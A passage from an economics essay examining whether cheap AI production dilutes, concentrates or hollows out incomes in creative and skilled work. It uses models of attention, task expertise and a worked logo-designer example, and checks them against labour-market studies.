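where $z$ stands for the pull of doing nothing new, such as keeping the apps one already has. A builder earns $p$ for each unit of attention and pays a fixed cost $k$ to enter.

Catovic sets $A$ at 10,000, $z$ at 100, and both $p$ and $k$ at 1. With 100 builders, each gets 50 units of attention and a profit of 49. With 1,000 builders, each gets about 9 units. Builders keep entering until there are 9,900, when each gets one unit and makes no profit. If AI then cuts the cost of entry by 90 per cent, the number of builders rises to 99,900 and each gets a tenth of a unit. This is dilution, the fall in each seller's share of attention or revenue when supply grows faster than demand.

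Catovic argues that if total attention grew, for example because AI assistants looked for products on their users' behalf, new builders would enter and absorb the gain. In the example, doubling total attention brings in another 10,000 builders and still leaves each with one unit, because entry stops at a level of attention per builder that depends only on $k$ and $p$.

Less attention for each product does not have to mean lower pay for each person, though. The model assumes that each builder makes only one product. If AI cuts the work on an app from ten weeks to one, a developer can build ten apps in those ten weeks. If each app then gets a tenth of the attention, her weekly earnings stay the same. Zero profit also still leaves her normal pay for her time, if the cost of entry includes it. The model therefore shows that cheap tools won't make the average builder rich, but not that they will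 make her poor.

### Does cheap production concentrate income?

Dilution affects the average seller. To explain why a few sellers might win most of the attention, Catovic lets products differ in quality and lets popularity attract more users. In each period a tenth of all attention moves, and it goes to product $i$ in proportion to

$$x_i^{\alpha}\,e^{\beta q_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the attention the product already has, $q_i$ is its quality and $\beta$ is how much users care about quality. The number $\alpha$ is the strength of reinforcement. At zero, popularity makes no difference. At one, a product with twice the users attracts twice as many new ones, if quality is equal. Catovic reports the following results for 1,000 builders.

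| Reinforcement ($\alpha$) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention held by the top 1% | 4.8% | 18.3% | 62.7% |
| Attention held by the top 10% | 21.1% | 54.6% | 91.4% |
| Typical (median) builder's attention, as a share of the average | 78% | 42% | 4% |

These percentages don't follow from the formula. When $\alpha$ is below 1 and $\beta$ is 1, as in Catovic's simulation, attention settles in proportion to $e^{q/(1-\alpha)}$. With Catovic's spread of quality, the top 1 per cent gets about 9 per cent of attention with no reinforcement and roughly a third when $\alpha$ is 0.5. When $\alpha$ is 1, the single best product gets nearly everything. Reinforcement therefore does concentrate attention, and by more than the table shows. Catovic also fits the model to Apple's App Store and reports a close match when $\alpha$ is 0.6, with the top 1 per cent of publishers taking about 70 per cent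 of downloads. The formula gives about 90 per cent at that setting. Even a true match would be weak evidence, because Catovic picked the value of $\alpha$ that fitted best.

The formula shows how small differences can grow, because with $\alpha$ at one half, reinforcement has the same effect as doubling every difference in quality. But nothing in the model makes $\alpha$ rise when building gets cheaper. If ten times as many builders enter and their products are as varied in quality as before, the top 1 per cent hold about the same share, but ten times as many people divide it, so each top seller's share falls along with everyone else's. If the newcomers' products are much worse, they take little from the existing top sellers, and the top 1 per cent's share rises mainly because the count now includes many sellers who earn almost nothing.

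Cheap production leads to a winner-take-most market only if something else happens too. For example, buyers who face thousands of unfamiliar products may choose names they know, which would raise $\alpha$. Catovic describes the paper as mainly a synthesis of known ideas and treats its conclusions about market structure as conjectures. Data on books, apps and the subscription site Patreon can test these conjectures better than a simulation can.

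### Tennis players and basketball players

People who expect a few stars to win everything often compare skilled work to professional sport, but sports vary widely in how they pay players. In tennis, pay falls steeply even among the best. Jannik Sinner and Carlos Alcaraz won $37.9 million in prize money in 2025, almost as much as the $39.8 million won by the other eight men in the top ten combined (Sportskeeda, *Carlos Alcaraz vs Jannik Sinner*, 2025). Only 12 men had passed $3 million before the season's last big tournament (Tennis365, *Prize money earned by Alcaraz, Sinner, Djokovic, Zverev in 2025*, 2025).

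Men's tennis has had a minimum income only since 2024. For 2025, ATP (2024) set it at $300,000 for the top 100, $200,000 for players ranked 101 to 175 and $100,000 for those ranked 176 to 250, if they play at least 15 events. The scheme, which also helps injured players and newcomers, paid out a little over $2 million in 2025 according to the ATP, or about a tenth of what Alcaraz won.

The National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's main professional basketball league, sets upper and lower limits on pay. For the 2026–27 season, each team has a salary cap of $165 million and must spend at least $148.5 million, according to Field Level Media's *NBA salary cap rises 6.5% as free-agent negotiations begin* (2026). Teams may exceed the cap in some cases, such as to keep one of their own stars, whereas American football teams can't exceed theirs, as Front Office Sports explains. The maximum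 salary for an NBA player in 2025–26 ranged from $38.7 million for the least experienced to $54.1 million for those with at least ten years in the league, according to Yardbarker. Maximum and minimum salaries rise and fall with the cap (Hoops Rumors, 2026). A team that spends only the required minimum still pays its 15 regular players an average of almost $10 million each.

Two things besides the pay rules protect ordinary basketball players. Even a star can't play all five positions, so his team has to hire other people. The players also bargain together. Sohoubah cites figures, some of them old, that put players' share of revenue at 50 per cent in the NBA and 17.5 per cent in tennis, where players are independent contractors who negotiate individually.

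Like tennis players, freelance illustrators, novelists and independent app developers work for themselves and pay their own costs, but they have no scheme like the ATP's to guarantee a minimum income. In tennis, one player's win is another's defeat, so better rackets for everyone don't produce more champions. A reader, though, can buy two novels, and better tools can make both worth more to her. There is also no agreed ranking that identifies the hundredth-best illustrator. Adler adds that athletes must all do the same task, while artists can use whatever unusual talent they have, so he thinks talent differs less among artists.

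Salaried programmers are more like basketball players, because a company builds a team whose members fill different positions. But a company can decide it needs three programmers instead of five, while a basketball team must field five players. Technology companies also have no league-wide rules that cap a leading AI researcher's pay or guarantee the others a minimum share of the budget.

### Bespoke work, taste and luck

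Much skilled work fits only one buyer. A bakery's logo is no use to a dentist, and a contract written for one sale won't do for another. The Los Angeles Times (1995), reviewing Frank and Cook's book, found the argument strong for sport and entertainment but less clear for executives, lawyers and other professionals. Even if AI does most of a job, the client still has to explain what she wants and someone has to judge the result. If those steps take two hours of a ten-hour job and AI does the rest instantly, the best designer can serve at most five times as many clients. That is a large gain for her and a real loss for her rivals, but it is far smaller than Ann's increase from 300 spectators to a million.

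Superstar effects also don't arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one, Koenig told the American Economic Association in *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023). The very good person then earns at most twice as much as a mediocre one. Adler gives plumbing as an example of a trade where buyers don't care about popularity, so a plumber who is as good as the others gets as much work.

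Supporters of the superstar case can reply that experts can turn custom work into a product. Frank and Cook give the example of tax advice, where accountants prepared each client's return by hand until a few software developers replaced thousands of them. AI makes such products easier to build, so a lawyer who knows one kind of contract very well could sell a tool that drafts it for everyone.

Differences in taste weaken the case in another way. In Catovic's formula, each product has a single quality that all users agree on. But if half of readers love crime novels and the other half can't stand them, no one novelist can win over both halves. Each genre may still have its own stars, and people like to have read or watched the same things as their friends. Differences in taste therefore tend to split the income among the stars of many genres, and how many people can live on it depends on how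 many buyers each genre has.

If early luck helps decide who succeeds, a few people can still take most of the income, but they may not be the best. In Catovic's model, if popularity attracts users strongly enough, a few products win most of the attention even when all are equally good. *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (2020) points out that luck also matters more when contestants are close in ability. So if AI makes novels or songs more similar in quality, talent will be a worse guide to who becomes a star, though there may be as many stars as before.

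The economist Paul Ormerod argues in *The economics of superstars* that the arts were extremely unequal long before the internet, and that AI is one more challenge for them. If he is right, a high share of income going to top earners in music or publishing in 2026 is not by itself a sign that AI has concentrated income. The share would need to have risen more than in a comparison group that AI barely affects.

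## The case for a split market, and the case that it depends on the occupation

Work can also become a commodity at the low end of a market while prices at the top stay high. A café owner who needs a picture for tonight's menu may be happy with one from an AI tool, while a publisher still pays a well-known illustrator for the cover of its biggest novel. The illustrators most at risk are then the competent ones in the middle, whose work is better than the tool's but not by enough to justify the price. The result is a hollow middle, with little left between cheap AI-made work and expensive human work.

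### Why being better than AI may not be enough

A theoretical model from January 2026 turns this idea into a comparison of costs. With AI, anyone can make work up to a fixed quality ceiling, $\bar{q}_A$, at almost no cost. By hand, a worker can go as high as her skill allows, but better work takes much longer. The cost of making something of quality $q$ is

$$C_A(q) = \kappa + c_A\,q \quad (q \le \bar{q}_A), \qquad C_H(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\,q^2$$

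The first formula is for AI, where $\kappa$ is the fixed cost of learning to use the tool and $c_A$ is the small cost of each extra unit of quality. The second is for work by hand, where $\gamma$ sets how steeply the cost rises. Because this formula squares quality, work that is twice as good costs four times as much to make by hand. In the model, AI can reach at most 65 per cent of the best human quality.

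In an invented market for book covers, quality is scored out of 100. Making a cover by hand costs, in dollars, one tenth of the square of its score. AI covers score 65 and sell for $60, and publishers value each point of quality at $30. So the most a publisher will pay for a hand-made cover is $60 plus $30 for every point it scores above 65.

| Quality of the hand-made cover | Cost to the illustrator | Most the publisher will pay | Gain or loss |
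|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | $490 | $210 | −$280 |
| 80 | $640 | $510 | −$130 |
| 90 | $810 | $810 | $0 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $1,110 | +$110 |

Before AI, an 80-point cover was worth $2,400 to the publisher, and the illustrator could easily cover her costs as long as the best illustrators were too busy to take every job. Now only illustrators who score above 90 can cover their costs working by hand. The others, including those who score between 65 and 90 and do better work than AI, can either use AI and sell the same 65-point covers as everyone else or leave the trade.

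The model is less informative about who uses AI and who leaves. Skill doesn't affect what the tool produces, so everyone who uses it earns the same profit, and the formulas don't determine which illustrators stay and which leave. A simulation built on the model adds a separate rule that people leave when their savings run out or when they expect to earn less than their outside option.

### What the simulation can and cannot support

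In one version of the simulation, 1,000 consumers differ in how much they care about quality. Before AI, 14.4 per cent of them buy something. Afterwards, 12.8 per cent buy from a human and 35.4 per cent buy AI work. Human creators sell less and cut their price from 2.32 to 2.00, so their total revenue falls by about a quarter. Most buyers of AI work had bought nothing before. The paper also gives a 72 per cent fall in the average price, but this can't be right, because nobody pays less than 1.10. Weighted by sales, the fall is about 42 per cent.

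A second version simulates 50 human creators and three AI providers over 200 periods. The number of active humans drops almost to zero and then recovers to about 18 per cent of the original group. The survivors are those who moved from technical skill towards creativity. But the simulation assumes that AI improves much faster at technique than at creativity. An automated search also chose some of the settings and favoured those that left human creators in the market, so the 18 per cent is partly a result of that search.

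The gap in the middle also depends on assuming that each worker uses either AI or handwork, not both. Suppose an illustrator can instead buy the 65-point AI cover for $60 and improve it. By the cost formula, raising it from 65 to 80 points costs her about $218, for a total of $278, and the publisher will pay up to $510. She can now make a living in the middle of the market, at least until other illustrators do the same and push the price down. This works only if an AI draft saves work on a better final version. It does for subtitles, which post-editors correct line by line, but it may not for a picture whose composition is wrong, because the illustrator has to start again.

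If mid-priced sellers kept their customers as AI spread, or the most expensive sellers lost as much as the rest, that would be evidence against the idea that AI mainly hurts the middle of the market. Chakrabarty and Liu (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, found substantial AI text in some of Amazon's top-selling self-published novels, which also doesn't fit a clean split in which AI stays out of the top of the market.

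### If AI's quality ceiling keeps rising

A small rise in the ceiling can threaten even the top of the market. If the ceiling in the book-cover example rises from 65 to 68, the score an illustrator needs to break even rises from 90 to 98. At a ceiling of 70, even a perfect cover loses money. The break-even score rises faster than the ceiling because each extra point costs more to produce by hand than the one before. At that ceiling, handwork survives only if some publishers value quality far more. A publisher who values a point at $60 would still pay $1,860 for the perfect cover.

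*Dream machine* (2026), a book about the creative industries, argues that AI's creative quality has a structural limit, which it calls the slop ceiling, and that this limit will hold. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. For workmanship, that burden seems to belong to the book instead, since AI images, songs and code have kept improving since 2022. Its advice to creative workers has a firmer basis. It recommends live performance, films whose value depends on knowing who made them, and public promises not to use generative AI, like those of the games studios Larian and Jagex.

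Buyers who want these things are paying for a human maker as well as for quality. If publishers would pay $300 extra for a cover because a person made it, any illustrator who scored 79 or more could meet her costs, even with the ceiling at 70. Such a preference would help the middle of the market as well as the top, but only if it applied to the kind of work in question and buyers could check who had made it.

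### Which tasks AI takes

In the hollow-middle model, a job is one product with one quality. Autor and Thompson treat it as a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of expertise, so they expect results to differ by occupation. Their framework explains why computers reduced the number of bookkeepers but raised their pay, while increasing the number of inventory clerks and lowering their pay.

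It assumes that people who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the reverse. It also assumes that each worker has to do all the tasks in her job that machines don't do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

A hypothetical translator of medicine leaflets spends half her time on standard passages that any bilingual person could translate, and half on dosages and side effects, which require training in pharmacology. Trained translators earn $60 an hour, and other bilingual people earn $25. A leaflet takes her four hours and costs $240.

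- **AI takes the standard passages.** A leaflet now takes two hours, and only trained translators can do what is left. At $60 an hour the price falls to $120. If clients then want more than twice as many leaflets, there aren't enough trained translators to go round and their pay rises above $60.
- **AI takes the dosages and side effects.** A leaflet again takes two hours, but any bilingual person can now do the rest. Newcomers arrive and push pay down towards $25. The price drops towards $50, clients order more leaflets, and more people work on them.

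Lecture slides from MIT (2026) set out what the framework predicts for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks.

| | AI takes expert tasks | AI takes simple tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Rises | Rises |
| Average expertise of the remaining work | Falls | Rises |
| Employment | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Pay | Stays level or falls | Rises |

Generative AI can have both effects within one profession. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI frees senior software engineers from the chore of routine code, leaving them more time for design and difficult problems. For junior engineers, writing code that works was the main skill they had to sell. The framework predicts lower pay for juniors, and possibly more of them, as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skill enter the field. Medicine could change in a similar way. If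 AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay may fall while nurse practitioners take on work that the rules now often reserve for doctors.

### How well the expertise framework has held up

To test the framework without judging each task themselves, Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in official job descriptions, on the principle that specialised tasks need rare, specialised vocabulary. Across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required went with an 18 per cent rise in pay, while employment tended to fall. Separately, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

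Since the release of ChatGPT, the evidence on pay has mostly fitted the framework, but the evidence on jobs has not. Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of job adverts, which King's College London reported, found the predicted difference in wages, but adverts fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks. In *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink said his separate British research found that firms with more exposed staff had cut hiring, and that their junior employment in particular had fallen. If AI is taking juniors' expert tasks, the framework would predict more junior jobs.

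Klein Teeselink suspects that firms are holding back on hiring because they don't know whether they will need people in a few years, not because they have already automated the work. The effects of AI may also take time to appear, because people need to retrain. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate that when AI makes skilled occupations easier to enter, about 80 per cent of the long-run effect on pay gaps arrives within nine years. If junior employment in these occupations is still falling when the uncertainty has passed, that will be strong evidence against the employment half of the framework.

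Studies that look only at AI exposure can't settle the question. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that pay was 4.9 per cent lower in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure than in those at the 10th, with no detectable change in employment. That average combines jobs that lost their simple tasks with jobs that lost their expert ones. PwC's *Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) separates the two and puts medical secretaries among those losing expert tasks, but it bases its method on Klein Teeselink and Carey's, so it is not a fully independent check on their findings.

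The assumption that a job's tasks stay together is weaker for freelancers than for employees. Autor and Thompson point out that professionals file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. But a client on a freelance platform can buy one task at a time. If the client can hire a pharmacologist for an hour to check the dosages in a medicine leaflet, the translator no longer needs to understand them, with or without AI.

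Occupations may also be too broad a unit of analysis. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) model workers who have different skills for different tasks. When AI takes over one task, workers' skills at the remaining tasks matter more, so two people in the same occupation can fare very differently. Freund and Mann project that moderate exposure to AI helps workers on average and high exposure harms them, and that social skills gain value while analytical skills lose it.

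### Two long-run scenarios

In the formal model, AI takes over an occupation's tasks in order, from the simplest to the most expert. Workers earn more while it takes the simpler ones. Once it takes the last task that requires expertise, anyone can do the remaining work, so newcomers enter and pay falls to the level of other unskilled work. Employment in the occupation rises at first and later shrinks. Higher pay in an AI-exposed job may therefore be followed by lower pay. Real automation doesn't always start with the simplest tasks, however. Amazon's software took most of the thinking out of warehouse jobs, and its robots may now take over the lifting and leave more technical work.

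Autor and Thompson describe two possible outcomes. In the first, AI creates work that nobody can yet imagine. About 60 per cent of Americans in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940, and government statisticians did not recognise "data scientist" as a job until 2018. New work pays a premium because few people can do it at first, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. But displaced workers seldom earn that premium. Displaced factory workers rarely became programmers, and Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists will become AI researchers.

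In the second scenario, machines do every task better and more cheaply, so human labour stops being scarce. Beachfront property and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell. Workers receive roughly 60 per cent of the value that rich economies produce. Autor and Thompson fear for democracy if that income disappears, and propose giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will still work in jobs much like today's, and less sure about 2040 and 2050.

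In the second scenario, nearly all skilled work would become a commodity, except where buyers value human work for its own sake. The market would no longer have a hollow middle, because the upper part would become a commodity too.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, think demand for professionals can hold up even as AI improves. They divide knowledge work into three layers: deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it, which includes testing the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has compressed the middle layer and left the other two largely unchanged, because both require a deep understanding of the product and the business, which takes time to build.

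Their main evidence comes from software. Among 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, AI agents raised the number of lines written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30 per cent. Earlier studies estimated that developers spend 9 to 61 per cent of their time coding. If AI cut coding time to nothing and changed nothing else, each developer could finish 1.1 to 2.6 times as much work. Customers would have to buy 10 to 156 per cent more software to keep the same number of developers busy.

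Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers to buy more software as it gets cheaper. More productive farms needed fewer workers because people can eat only so much, but the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold. The argument is less secure for other trades. A worker whose price halves, like the subtitler who moved to post-editing, needs twice as many orders to earn the same. Klein Teeselink told Singh that economists don't know much about which occupations' customers would buy that much more. He would hire an interior designer every time he moved house if the price fell by 80 per cent, but a shop owner seems less likely to buy five logos after a similar fall in price.

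Narayanan and Kapoor give two responses to the prospect of much better AI. First, once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can delegate it, so it gives no one an advantage and people move on to harder decisions. Second, societies can choose, through law and professional norms, to keep a person accountable for the result. The first response holds only while people are better than AI at those harder decisions. In chess, human-computer teams beat computers alone for a short time, until the computers no longer needed the help. The second could hold for longer, but it depends on voters and customers continuing to insist on human accountability. Their view would be weaker if software releases began to catch up with the growth in code, or if companies regularly shipped important software that no person had checked and kept their customers.

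Even if people still do the deciding and delivering, there may be fewer of them. One engineer can be responsible for the work of many agents, just as the leading architect can take on clients she used to turn away. Steady employment also doesn't guarantee steady pay, as the findings of Azar and colleagues suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect large shifts, with some engineers gaining and others losing.

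People who only execute are the most exposed. According to DeLong's *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, the number of computer programmers in the United States fell from 500,000 in 1995 to 250,000 in 2025, when there were also 2.25 million software developers, whose jobs cover more of the three layers. A freelance illustrator who works to a detailed brief is in much the same position as the programmers, because the client has already made the decisions.

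## A worked example: when more output per person raises pay at the top, and when it does not

An illustrator who works to a detailed brief can lose out to AI in two ways. AI can make her rivals' drawings nearly as good as hers, or it can let one rival do the work of ten. These changes affect pay differently, and the small model below separates their effects. The model uses invented round numbers and does not describe a real market.

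### The market before AI

Every month 1,000 clients each want one logo. There are 100 professional designers. A logo by the weakest is worth $201 to a client, one by the next weakest $202, and so on up to the best designer, Clara, whose logos are worth $300. An unlimited number of entrants can also make logos worth $200. Each designer or entrant can either make ten logos a month or earn $2,000 a month doing something else. The clients all have the same tastes and know how good each designer is.

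The professionals can do all 1,000 jobs, so the entrants get none. But the entrants still limit what the professionals can charge. An entrant would need $200 a job to match the $2,000 a month available elsewhere, and a client who paid that for a logo worth $200 would gain nothing. Clara's logo is worth $100 more, so she can charge up to $300 before the client would do better with an entrant. At that price she earns $3,000 a month. The weakest professional charges $201 and earns $2,010.

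The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let $c$ be the monthly income available elsewhere, $n$ the number of jobs a person can do in a month, $v$ the worth of a designer's own job and $v_0$ the worth of a job by the best person left without work. That person would accept $c/n$ for a job, which would leave the client $v_0 - c/n$ better off. A working designer has to leave the client at least as well off, so the most she can charge is $c/n + (v - v_0)$. Multiplying by $n$ gives her income:

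$$\text{income} = c + n\,(v - v_0)$$

Ricardo used this idea in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) to explain the rent on farmland. He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 measures of corn for the same labour and capital. While the best land can feed everyone, it earns no rent. When a growing population has to farm the second grade too, the best land earns a rent of 10 measures, and when it has to farm the third, 20. The rent rises because the alternative to the best land is worse, even though the best land is no more fertile than before.

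### Four things AI could do

In case 1, AI shrinks every quality gap to a tenth of its size. An entrant's logo is now worth $290, the weakest professional's is worth $290.10, and Clara's is still worth $300. Entrants charge $200 as before, so Clara can charge only $210, and her income falls to $2,100. Clients gain because they now get a logo worth at least $290 for about $200.

In case 2, the quality gaps stay the same, but AI lets each person do 100 jobs a month, so the ten best designers can serve all 1,000 clients. The eleventh designer, the best one left without work, makes logos worth $290 and would do them for $20 each. Clara's logos are worth $10 more, so she can charge $30 and earns $3,000, the same as before AI. The second-best designer's income falls from $2,990 to $2,900 and the tenth's from $2,910 to $2,100. The other ninety have to find work elsewhere.

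Clara's income stays the same only because the designers' logos are evenly spaced in value. She does ten times as many jobs, but her lead over the best designer without work is a tenth of what it was. If her logos had been worth $350 and everyone else's had been worth the same as before, her income would have risen from $3,500 to $8,000.

In Case 3, there are also ten times as many clients. The 100 professionals all have work, so the best people without work are once again the entrants. Clara can charge $120 a job and earns $12,000, while the weakest professional earns $2,100. She used to earn about one and a half times as much as he did and now earns nearly six times as much, although he is slightly better off too.

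Case 4 is case 3 with the quality gaps shrunk tenfold. Clara's price falls to $30 and her income returns to $3,000.

| | Jobs per person | Clients | Clara's lead | Clara's price per job | Clara's income | Weakest working designer's price | Designers with work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1,000 | $100 | $300 | $3,000 | $201.00 | 100 |
| Case 1 | 10 | 1,000 | $10 | $210 | $2,100 | $200.10 | 100 |
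| Case 2 | 100 | 1,000 | $10 | $30 | $3,000 | $21.00 | 10 |
| Case 3 | 100 | 10,000 | $100 | $120 | $12,000 | $21.00 | 100 |
| Case 4 | 100 | 10,000 | $10 | $30 | $3,000 | $20.10 | 100 |

In case 4 every professional earns what they earned before AI, for ten times as many logos. Clients together still spend $250,500 a month. In case 3 they spend $705,000, so Clara can earn $12,000 only if clients nearly triple their spending on logos.

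Real gains in output have mostly been much smaller than tenfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which AI usually raised productivity by 15 to 30 per cent in real workplaces, though the newest AI agents may raise it more. If each designer could do 12.5 jobs instead of ten and demand stayed the same, 80 designers would have work and Clara would still earn $3,000. If demand also grew by a quarter, she would earn $3,250, but a one-fifth fall in her lead over the entrants would cancel the gain.

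### If entrants would work for $500

In case 1, Clara still earns a little over $2,000 because the entrants could earn that much elsewhere too. If the entrants instead lived where pay is lower and would accept $500 a month, they would charge $50 a job. Clara could charge only $60 and would earn $600 a month, so she would leave design for the $2,000 job. The other 99 professionals would do the same, and entrants would make all the logos.

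These entrants would have driven Clara out even before AI, because with a lead of $100 she could have earned only $1,500 against them. AI makes a difference if it brings them into the market.

Higher output per person can protect the best designers from low-cost competition. If each designer did 100 jobs and there were ten times as many clients, as in case 3, Clara would earn $10,500 even against entrants willing to work for $500. Only designers with a lead of less than $15 would leave. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this contest between higher output and easier entry a "productivity–scarcity race". In their model, the strength of each effect depends on how much demand responds to price.

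### Leverage multiplied by the surviving lead

Clara's pay above her outside option equals the number of jobs she can do multiplied by her lead over the best designer left without work. A tool that raises her output tenfold and cuts her lead to a tenth leaves her pay unchanged. Demand also affects her pay, because it determines who is left without work. If the number of clients in case 2 grew from 1,000 to 4,000, forty designers would have work and Clara would earn $6,000.

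Chief executives are an extreme example of leverage. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) uses a formula of the same kind, in which the value of a small difference in talent is proportional to the size of the firm the executive runs. Fitted to American data, the formula implies that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a firm's value by only 0.016 per cent, yet the top executive earned over 500 per cent more. Nobody can measure executives' talent directly, so the 0.016 per cent is inferred from the model. This estimate would be wrong if executives largely set their own pay, as some economists believe.

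Ordinary pay data fit the same pattern. In the United States, actors near the top earn 4.2 times as much as the typical actor, while truck drivers near the top earn only 1.4 times as much as the typical driver, according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). An actor can reach millions of people while a driver can drive only one truck, though the jobs differ in other ways too.

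A better worker's lead in dollars, which is the lead that matters, can grow while the percentage lead shrinks. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, describes a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which a job's value is the product of the quality of its tasks. Suppose a job has two tasks and workers spend an hour on each. One worker reaches a quality of 10 on both tasks and a better one reaches 12, so their jobs are worth $100 and $144. AI then does one task for both workers at a quality of 15. Each worker spends both hours on the other task and does it twice as well, reaching 20 and 24. Their jobs are now worth $300 and $360, so the better worker's lead has grown from $44 to $60 but fallen from 44% to 20%.

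The better worker's lead has fallen from 44 to 20 per cent but risen from $44 to $60, so she can earn more than before. In a study that reported only percentages, this would look like levelling. If the AI's quality had been only 10, the lead would have narrowed to $40.

### What the model leaves out

Real clients have different tastes. Suppose ten of Clara's clients each month like her style enough to pay an extra $50 for a logo. She could then earn $500 more a month in every case in the table, even after AI had shrunk the quality gaps. But higher output wouldn't increase this part of her income unless more people came to like her style.

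Clients often can't judge quality before they hire. If they couldn't tell Clara from an entrant, they would pay her the entrant's price, and she would earn $2,000 however good her work was. Her pay therefore depends on her reputation as well as her skill. A designer who became famous by luck could charge as if she had a lead, which is close to Adler's account of stardom.

AI could also make good designers harder to find. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the source of the hollow-middle model, assumes that buyers differ in how much they value quality and that each additional piece of AI work raises search costs. In the model, if search costs rise enough, some of the buyers who value quality most stop buying.

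### When one product can serve everyone

Suppose Clara makes an app and all the clients want the same one. She can sell it to everybody, as the comedian Ann could with her show once television arrived. So in the formula, the number of jobs Clara can do becomes the size of the market. Her app is worth $300 to each client and the next-best designer's is worth $299. With 1,000 clients, she earns $2,000 plus $1 from each of them, or $3,000. With a million clients, she earns $1,002,000.

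But more demand no longer brings work for the other 99. In case 3, it created jobs for weaker designers because Clara's hours were limited. Here she can sell any number of copies, so the others can make a living only if customers' tastes differ.

This calculation also assumes that a rival will build an app only if he expects to earn $2,000 from it. If he has already built one, he can cut his price almost to nothing, as Ann's rival Ben did, and Clara earns only her $1 a client.

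### What evidence has to settle

Experiments can give strong and weak workers the same AI tool to test whether quality gaps shrink when everyone has AI. To predict pay, they would need to measure the gap in what the work is worth to buyers, and to include people AI brings into the trade as well as those already in it.

Even if the gaps remain, buyers may stop paying for them, either because they can't tell who is better or because cheaper work is good enough. Data on hiring and prices can show whether people with good records still get work and earn higher rates.

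How many people have work depends mainly on whether demand grows, as comparing cases 2 and 3 shows. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, found that over two centuries of American textile, steel and car production, higher productivity at first created jobs, because people bought much more as prices fell. Once people had most of what they wanted, further gains cut jobs. Growth in the early years of a technology is therefore weak evidence about what comes later. Fortune (2026) asks whether clients have a large unmet need for legal memos and consultants' slides, or whether most of that demand was already being served. OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework* now includes the response of demand to price as one of three factors for assessing more than 900 occupations, alongside AI exposure and the need for a person to do the work.

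The designers in the model work for themselves and use AI for free, so any gain they can't keep goes to clients. If the tool's supplier charged $10 a job, entrants would have to pay the fee too, so every designer could raise prices by $10, and clients would bear the cost as long as they kept buying. An employer could take a share of Clara's premium if no one else was bidding for her. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that small firms with AI will bid hard for key staff, because losing one key engineer is a disaster for a firm of ten people and hardly matters to a firm of 10,000. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) is less hopeful. In its model, AI narrows skill gaps while value moves to scarce assets that a few firms own. Whether inequality rises overall depends on who controls the technology and how much of their profits firms share with workers.

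## Does AI narrow or widen the gap between workers?

In the invented logo market, Clara's income depended on how much of her lead over other designers remained after AI arrived. Economists have studied how AI changes such leads by giving an AI tool to some workers and not to others, then comparing how much weaker and stronger workers improve. Most of the early studies found that weaker workers improved more, which narrowed the gap.

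### The studies behind the levelling claim

Soon after ChatGPT came out, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang asked 453 college-educated professionals to do tasks such as writing reports and delicate emails, and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. That group took 40 per cent less time and produced work that graders rated 18 per cent better, as Marciniak (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. People who had written badly without ChatGPT gained the most. But *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that most of the ChatGPT users submitted its text unchanged or nearly so, and spent an average of three minutes editing. Much of the gap between weak and strong writers may have closed because both were submitting text that ChatGPT wrote.

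For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server as fast as they could. Some had GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as the programmer typed. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 56 per cent. These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished, and the true saving could lie anywhere between 21 and 89 per cent.

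This experiment is weak evidence that AI narrows the gap between workers, though economists often cite it to support that claim. The time saved fell by about eight minutes for each extra year of experience, but chance would produce an estimate at least that large about six times in a hundred even if experience had no effect. Programmers aged 25 to 44 also gained more than the rest.

The strongest early evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 per cent more. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

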